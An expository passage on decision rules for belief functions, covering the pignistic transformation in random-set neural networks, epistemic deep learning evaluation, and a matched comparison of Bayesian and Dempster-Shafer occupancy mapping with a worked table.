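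The rules differed more when Ma and Denœux added noise to simulated test data after training the network on clean data. Rules that nearly always chose a single class did worst. The pignistic rule chose sets of classes more often as the noise increased, and its average utility levelled off. The worst-case rule made the fewest errors. In another test, where the network left more mass uncommitted, the worst-case rule did relatively badly because it chose sets that were too large, and an optimistic rule was among the best. Ma and Denœux recommend cautious rules for highly uncertain environments, but say more experiments are needed to match rules to problems.

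### Neural networks that predict sets

In *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023), a network assigns belief to sets of similar classes, and dividing each set's mass equally among its classes can change which class is chosen. With 100 classes there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, so the method first groups the training images and keeps a limited number of sets whose classes overlap most. During training, the target belief for a set is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. The masses are then computed from the trained network's beliefs, and the predicted class is the one with the highest BetP.

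Manchingal and colleagues report that their network was more accurate than Bayesian networks and ensembles of several networks on several image benchmarks. They trained all the competing models from scratch. They also report that their network was less overconfident when someone had altered an image to mislead it. On two altered images of handwritten digits, a standard network gave wrong answers with 99 and 97 per cent confidence, while their network's confidence was 33 and 48 per cent.

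These results support the whole system, but they don't isolate the effect of the pignistic rule. The new network differs from a standard one in its output layer, training targets and loss function. To measure the rule's contribution, one would have to keep the trained network fixed and choose classes by belief, plausibility and BetP in turn.

Two later works also use BetP to turn a belief function into a single answer. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calculates accuracy from the class with the highest BetP. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses BetP to compare these networks with other kinds. It also uses the entropy of BetP, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, to represent uncertainty due to chance. One problem with this interpretation is that the entropy is the same for the informed agent and the ignorant agent betting on a coin. Both works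 separately measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge by the size of the credal set, which distinguishes the two agents.

### A matched comparison with Bayes

Robots often map a building by dividing it into cells and estimating whether each is occupied. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, argue that earlier comparisons of Bayesian and belief-function maps were unfair because researchers chose the sensor settings separately for each method. In one of Berlenko and Krinkin's experiments, belief functions had a 12 per cent advantage in boundary sharpness, but changing the settings gave the Bayesian method a 22 per cent advantage.

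To remedy this, they choose masses so that a single reading gives the same pignistic probability as the Bayesian method. If a Bayesian would give "occupied" a probability of 0.8 after one reading, the belief function gets mass 0.6 on {occupied} and 0.4 on {occupied, free}. Matching the probabilities from the plausibility transformation instead requires masses of 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows the effect of accumulating such readings if the Bayesian starts at 0.5 and the belief-function user applies Dempster's rule before calculating BetP.

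| Readings | Bayesian | BetP, pignistic matching | BetP, plausibility matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "occupied" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Two "occupied" | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Two "occupied", one "free" | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With pignistic matching, the Bayesian method did better on each measure in all 15 simulation comparisons, by small margins of 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1. With plausibility matching, belief functions gave sharper boundaries and more accurate probabilities in all 15. This may be because plausibility matching treats each reading as stronger evidence, as the figures above show. As in the example of the thirty sensors that report a friend or a foe, which method does better depends on how one interprets a single reading.

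Berlenko and Krinkin conclude that unmatched settings may explain at least part of the advantage earlier studies reported for belief functions. They compared only single probabilities, so their results don't cover uses of the gap between belief and plausibility, such as planning a route that is safe even in the worst case. When they used the maps for ordinary route planning, the two methods gave functionally identical results.
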